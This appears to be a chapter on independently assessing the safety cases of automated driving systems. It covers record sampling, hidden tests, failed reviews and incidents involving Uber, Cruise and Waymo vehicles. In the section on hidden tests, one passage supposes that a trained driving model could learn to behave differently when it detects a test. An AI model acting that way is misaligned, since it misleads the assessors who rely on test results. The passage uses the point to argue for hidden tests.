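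All of this wording comes from the guidance document that will accompany the rules, which is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes the May 2026 version, which covers confirmatory testing. Experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in July. In September, the UN working party asked for the revised text to go to the World Forum as an informal document in November 2026 and as an official document for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance will therefore remain a draft until March 2027 at the earliest. Regulation No. 185 could enter into force at the end of January, so the first manufacturers may apply before the guidance is final.

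### Drawing a sample of the records

Checking records takes less work than repeating tests. Suppose 5% of the shuttle's 4,000 simulation records are defective because the run used the wrong software version, sensor data are missing, or the verdict doesn't match what happened. The chance that n random records include no defective ones is about (1 − 0.05)ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 59 records. An assessor who checks 59 random records therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. The required sample size would be practically the same for 400,000 records.

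Finding nothing wrong in 59 records suggests that fewer than 5% are defective, but nearly 200 in the file still could be. If these were all false passes, the true pass rate would be about 95% instead of 99.8%. To have the same chance of finding a defect when only 1% of the records are defective, the assessor needs to check about 300. If only four in the whole file are defective, it needs to check about 2,100, which is more than half the file.

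The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognises every defective record it examines. If it notices only half of them, it needs to examine 119 records instead of 59. Software can check simple things, such as version numbers, in all 4,000 records, which leaves people free to compare verdicts with recordings.

The assessor has to draw its own sample of test runs from a complete list. If the developer removed 100 failed runs before handing over the file, sampling the remaining runs won't reveal it. The assessor might detect the removal from gaps in the run numbering, or by comparing the file with the simulator's own log of when it ran.

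A random sample supports a conclusion about the whole file, but it can miss a small and dangerous part of it. Only 40 of the 4,000 scenarios involve cyclists at roundabouts, so a random sample of 59 records has about a 55% chance of including none of them. An assessor concerned about these scenarios should read all 40 records.

Such a targeted sample supports a conclusion only about the records it came from. If the assessor picks 50 suspicious records and finds ten defective, it can't infer that 20% of the file is defective. If the 50 riskiest records are all sound, it can't infer that the others are too, unless there is a good reason to think that defects would appear in the riskiest records first. The assessor therefore needs both random and targeted samples and should report them separately. In the procedure by de Gelder and Op den Camp, the spot checks could be random, whereas the checks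 of tests with odd or missing results are targeted.

### Tests the developer hasn't seen

Even if every record is sound, the pass rate may mostly reflect fixes the developer made to pass known tests. The assessor can check this by writing variants of those tests that the developer hasn't seen and running the system on them.

A small number of variants can expose a problem. If the shuttle fails 0.2% of such variants, it has only about a 1 in 330 chance of failing two or more out of 40. Two failures would therefore be strong evidence that the 99.8% pass rate doesn't carry over to new cases. Forty passes would be much weaker evidence that it does, since by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

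Comparing results on hidden and known tests works only if the two sets are about equally hard. An assessor may prefer harder tests, or kinds of situation the developer never listed, because these can reveal faults that variants of known scenarios would not. But a high failure rate on such tests doesn't show that the developer's pass rate was wrong.

Hidden tests also guard against a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. A trained driving model could develop a milder form of this without anyone intending it, for example by learning to brake for the particular dummies on the developer's track.

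A test stops being hidden once the assessor reports a failure to the manufacturer, as the UN proposal suggests, so the assessor needs new scenarios to check the repair. Extra tests under an agreed protocol can fill a gap in coverage, but because they aren't hidden, they can't show how the shuttle performs when its developer hasn't prepared for the test.

### Reviews that failed

The Ministry of Defence hired a separate company, QinetiQ, to advise it independently on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. According to Haddon-Cave's 2009 review, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as complete. The review found that QinetiQ gave its approval without having read BAE's reports, so its independence didn't help. An assessor should therefore list in its report the documents its staff read and the tests they repeated,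 so that the authority can judge how thorough the review was.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a lack of organisational independence can keep safety information from an assessor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after a flight control system pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US House transport committee's final report (2020) describes an earlier simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in that system and considered the result catastrophic. Several employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

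Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The lesson for the shuttle is probably that the developer's staff can do much of the checking, but they need a way to report bad results straight to the assessor without asking a manager.

Assessors can also disagree. There seems to be little research on how much reviewers of safety cases agree in their verdicts, but a European project on chemical plants gives some indication. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen et al., 2002) compared seven teams that each analysed the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed greatly, but the teams that worked with probabilities still largely agreed on which hazards were serious. If safety cases are similar, an assessor's list of the worst problems deserves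 more trust than the assessor's estimate of the injury rate.

An authority can use two assessors to estimate how many defects both have missed. Suppose they read the shuttle's file separately, one finds ten defects and the other eight, and four are the same. The second assessor found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the defects, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. Together the assessors have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that the assessors think independently. If they tend to overlook the same things, they will find the same defects and underestimate how many remain.

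### Outside audits of driverless operators

Companies that run driverless taxis have also hired outsiders to examine them. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 m. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. The January 2024 report blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, among other things, which shows that a review can be critical even when its subject pays for it. But the report covered one crash and the company's response, and didn't establish whether the fleet was safe enough.

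Other audits examine a company's procedures. Waymo announced in 2025 that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise cars whose software is uncertain. Auditors of such a programme can check how the company trains its staff and whether the staff follow the rules. The auditors would need driving data to find out how often a car failed to request help when it needed it.

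The shuttle's developer might include a similar certificate in its safety case. Before giving it any weight, the assessor should find out which software version and records the auditors examined, which questions they considered, and whether they ran their own tests.

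## When evidence from operation overturns the judgement

Suppose the assessor approves the shuttle, and three months later it injures a pedestrian. The assessor's belief that the shuttle injures people no more often than the developer claimed may still have been true and justified. People in the town will probably say that the assessor got it wrong. They could mean that the belief was false, because the shuttle injures people more often than claimed, or that it was unjustified, because the evidence never supported it.

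After three months the shuttle has driven about 22,000 km. If it injures one person per million kilometres on average, the limit in the developer's claim, it had about a 2% chance of injuring someone by then. At ten times that rate, the chance would be about 20%. An injury this early is therefore a good reason to doubt the claim, though it doesn't refute it. A first injury after 800,000 km would be much weaker evidence, since a shuttle at the limit would have a 55% chance of injuring someone by then. One counterexample disproves a claim that allows no exceptions, such as "the shuttle always waits for a stopped school bus".

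A reviewer can decide whether the belief was justified by asking whether the assessor could have known about the problem from the evidence available at the time. That evidence should include whatever an obvious question or an easy test would have revealed, since otherwise an assessor could avoid blame by asking nothing. It shouldn't include facts that only the accident revealed. Warning signs look clearer to people who know the outcome, so a reviewer should work from the file as it stood on the day of approval.

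A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 may be a case where the belief was both true and justified. A Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. But that comparison comes from Waymo's own model. The US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into how the taxi should behave near schools at drop-off time, when a careful driver might have approached more slowly.

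### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crossing

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash happened at night on a dry, lit road, within the limits Uber had set for testing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

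The vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had designed this delay because it worried about false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to step in, had been looking at her phone.

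The design partly accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assumed no destination for them, but it could predict a crossing from their movement if it consistently classified them as pedestrians. It dealt poorly with a person whose classification kept changing. The design alone doesn't show whether Uber had left this situation off its list of tests, tested it too little, or wrongly judged that the software had passed.

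An assessor could have found the weakness by asking how the software predicted where pedestrians would go, since people cross roads everywhere. Uber had switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which left the operator as the remaining protection. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one less than five months earlier. Believing that the operator would catch whatever the software missed was therefore unjustified, and would have been even if the trip had ended safely.

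Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew how it should respond in that scenario, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

### San Francisco: a person under the car

The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 had tracked her for more than half a minute before hitting her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The taxi predicted paths for her and the car in the next lane that were consistent with a collision between them, but its software didn't account for that possibility. After the other car threw her into the taxi's lane, the taxi could still have avoided hitting her by braking immediately.

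A driverless taxi hit a woman, ran over her and stopped. It misclassified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping it began to pull over, which was its usual way of reaching a safe position. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but remote staff connected only after it had started moving again.

It seems fair to judge the two impacts separately from what the taxi did next. Other cars rarely throw someone into a taxi's lane, and Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event an "insane hypothetical", so an assessor might reasonably have missed it. But a taxi can lose track of a pedestrian it has just hit, however the collision began. An assessor could have asked how the taxi locates that person before it moves again. Unless Cruise had a convincing answer, the assessor would not have been justified in believing that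 the taxi would behave safely after a collision.

The software had a planned response to collisions, so collisions in general were on Cruise's list. Neither investigation covered safety engineering, so it is unknown whether the list included a trapped person or how Cruise tested for one. The engineering firm found no hardware or software failure, so testing only for malfunctions wouldn't have helped. Smith (2024) also points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors.

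### Austin: a stopped school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. From September 2025, Waymo taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature made the taxis move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the taxis predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the taxi drive past.

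Stopped school buses were clearly on Waymo's list of situations, since its taxis usually began by slowing or stopping for them. The recall report doesn't show whether Waymo tested the August release too little around stopped buses or wrongly passed it. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

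Waymo installed a repair in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what the recall report calls "successful validation". The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo appears to have tested this situation and wrongly passed it.

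At least one later incident had a different cause, though. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a taxi that stopped for a school bus in January and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past. The repaired software may have worked as intended, in which case testing the software alone would have missed the problem. The claim that the taxi waits for school buses therefore also depends on the remote staff.

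Someone who saw sound validation results in mid-November 2025 could have justifiably believed that the repair worked. That belief was hard to defend by late January, when CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations since the update. Waymo was also still learning about the buses after the rollout. It met the school district in December to review data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

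The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to the cameras on the city's buses.

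### Measurements that can contradict the safety case

The developer can decide before launch which results would contradict its claims. UL 4600, the safety-case standard, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or the evidence no longer supports it. The number of completed trips isn't such an indicator, because no value would contradict a safety claim.

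The shuttle's developer might choose these, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary braking rarely injures passengers | Unnecessary hard stops | More than 100 per million km |
| The simulator reproduces most real failures | Share of road failures that recur in simulation | Below 80% |
| The list of situations omits little | Encounters of a type not seen before | More than one per 2,400 km |
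| Remote staff give correct answers | Errors in a random sample of answers | More than 1 in 1,000 |

These indicators can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. If the shuttle makes five unnecessary hard stops in its first 10,000 km, the developer has good reason to investigate, because a shuttle exactly at the threshold would make five or more in only about one in 270 such periods. The indicator also points to the part of the argument that failed, which an injury count doesn't.

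If a shuttle doesn't recognise a school bus's stop arm, its logs won't show that it failed to stop for one. The assessor should therefore ask for some evidence that doesn't depend on the shuttle's software, such as footage from buses, complaints and reports from the fire service.

### What should reopen the case

Manufacturers who monitor their vehicles under the new UN rules must also report to the authority. The UN guidelines behind the rules distinguish prompt reports of serious occurrences from periodic summaries. Reportable events include crashes, driving outside the ODD, failing to reach a safe stop when one is needed, and discovering a new situation that matters for safety. The assessor should take the exact categories and deadlines from the final text of the regulation.

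Reporting works only if the reports are complete. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The state said this was partly because the company hadn't disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise cites this reason in its statement on the investigations. An authority that knew only about the first impact would have thought the failure much less serious.

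It would be better to reopen the safety case whenever an event contradicts one of its premises, a repair fails, or somebody finds a mistake in the original evidence than to go by an event's severity, which is a poor guide. Waymo's taxis hit nobody while passing the school buses, yet each violation contradicted a claim that any safety case for those streets would need. The Santa Monica collision injured a child but may be compatible with everything the developer claimed. Once the case is reopened, the assessor can check which claims depended on the premise in question. For example, if the shuttle's simulator draws parked vans slightly see-through, the assessor needs to recheck every passed test that involved a parked van, but not the brake tests.

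### New versions, towns and seasons

The August release shows why a long record may not apply to new software. The feature that caused the trouble was old and had apparently been harmless until Waymo changed the predictions it relied on. Koopman argues that if the failures were new, Waymo's earlier miles came from different software and evidently didn't predict how the new version would behave around school buses. A developer therefore has to retest the changed part and every function that uses it.

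Different changes affect different evidence.

| Change | Evidence that usually still applies | Evidence the developer needs again |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | How often each situation occurs on the route | Results for every function that uses the changed code |
| New town | Braking distance, sensor range | Frequencies of situations, local signs and vehicles, completeness of the list |
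| New season | Road layout, most traffic rules | Grip, low sun, dirt on the sensors, pedestrians in thick coats |

For a new version, the shuttle's developer can rerun all 4,000 scenarios and add new variants. It can also feed its 10,000 recorded encounters to both versions and examine every case in which they decide differently. If it finds none, then by the rule of three the versions probably differ in fewer than 3 encounters out of 10,000, which is still up to 50 per million kilometres. At that upper limit, the risk from these encounters stays below one injury per million kilometres only if fewer than one in 50 of them injures someone. Replaying recordings therefore restores much of the confidence, but not all of it, and it can't show how other people would react to the new version's driving.

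The developer needs real observations from a new town or season, because the old recordings don't contain what has changed. It could drive the new route with a supervisor and compare the encounters with its list. It could keep the shuttle out of snow until the developer has winter results. After a failed repair, the next version should have to pass a different, harder test, since the failed version passed the old one.

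### Approval in stages

Some evidence comes only from operation, so an authority may approve a system in stages, beginning with a few vehicles, a short route or certain hours. The main argument for approving in stages is that it limits the harm from a mistaken judgement. Suppose a hidden fault makes the shuttle injure ten people per million kilometres. Ten shuttles would drive 876,000 km in a year and injure about nine people. If they were limited to 30,000 km in total before the first review, the expected number of people injured by then would be 0.3.

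Like the road trial, a first stage without injuries would prove little about the injury rate, so the conditions for expanding the service have to be based on more frequent events, such as unnecessary hard stops. The authority should set these conditions beforehand, along with the conditions for returning the service to an earlier stage.

California restricted a service in this way in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction area. The taxis could still use ordinary streets, so the state limited the risk without ending the whole service. Waymo had begun freeway rides there in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after its taxis entered construction zones, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The corrections made before the July return were evidently not enough.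 CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections.

Critics object that approving a system in stages means testing unproven machines on the public. Pedestrians and cyclists can't opt out the way passengers can by choosing another taxi. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were using its buses, and Waymo refused, arguing that its taxis are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. Neither claim has been independently checked in public. He suggests something like the penalty points on a human driver's licence, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop or to leave the dangerous situation out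 of its ODD.

The objection is convincing when a developer tests on public roads what it could have tested elsewhere. Uber, for example, could have staged a person pushing a bicycle on a closed track. The objection is weaker when the developer has already done the feasible tests and the evidence supports an acceptable risk at the first stage. Some uncertainty then remains that only service can reduce, and refusing every such system would also block any that are safer than human drivers.

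Even then, the people exposed to the risk need someone outside the company who can stop the service. If Waymo had paused service in Austin during school hours while it worked on the repair, it would have lost some rides but removed most of the risk to the children. The shuttle's town could write such a pause into the approval, so that a single violation near a school bus would suspend trips during those hours until the assessor accepted the repair.
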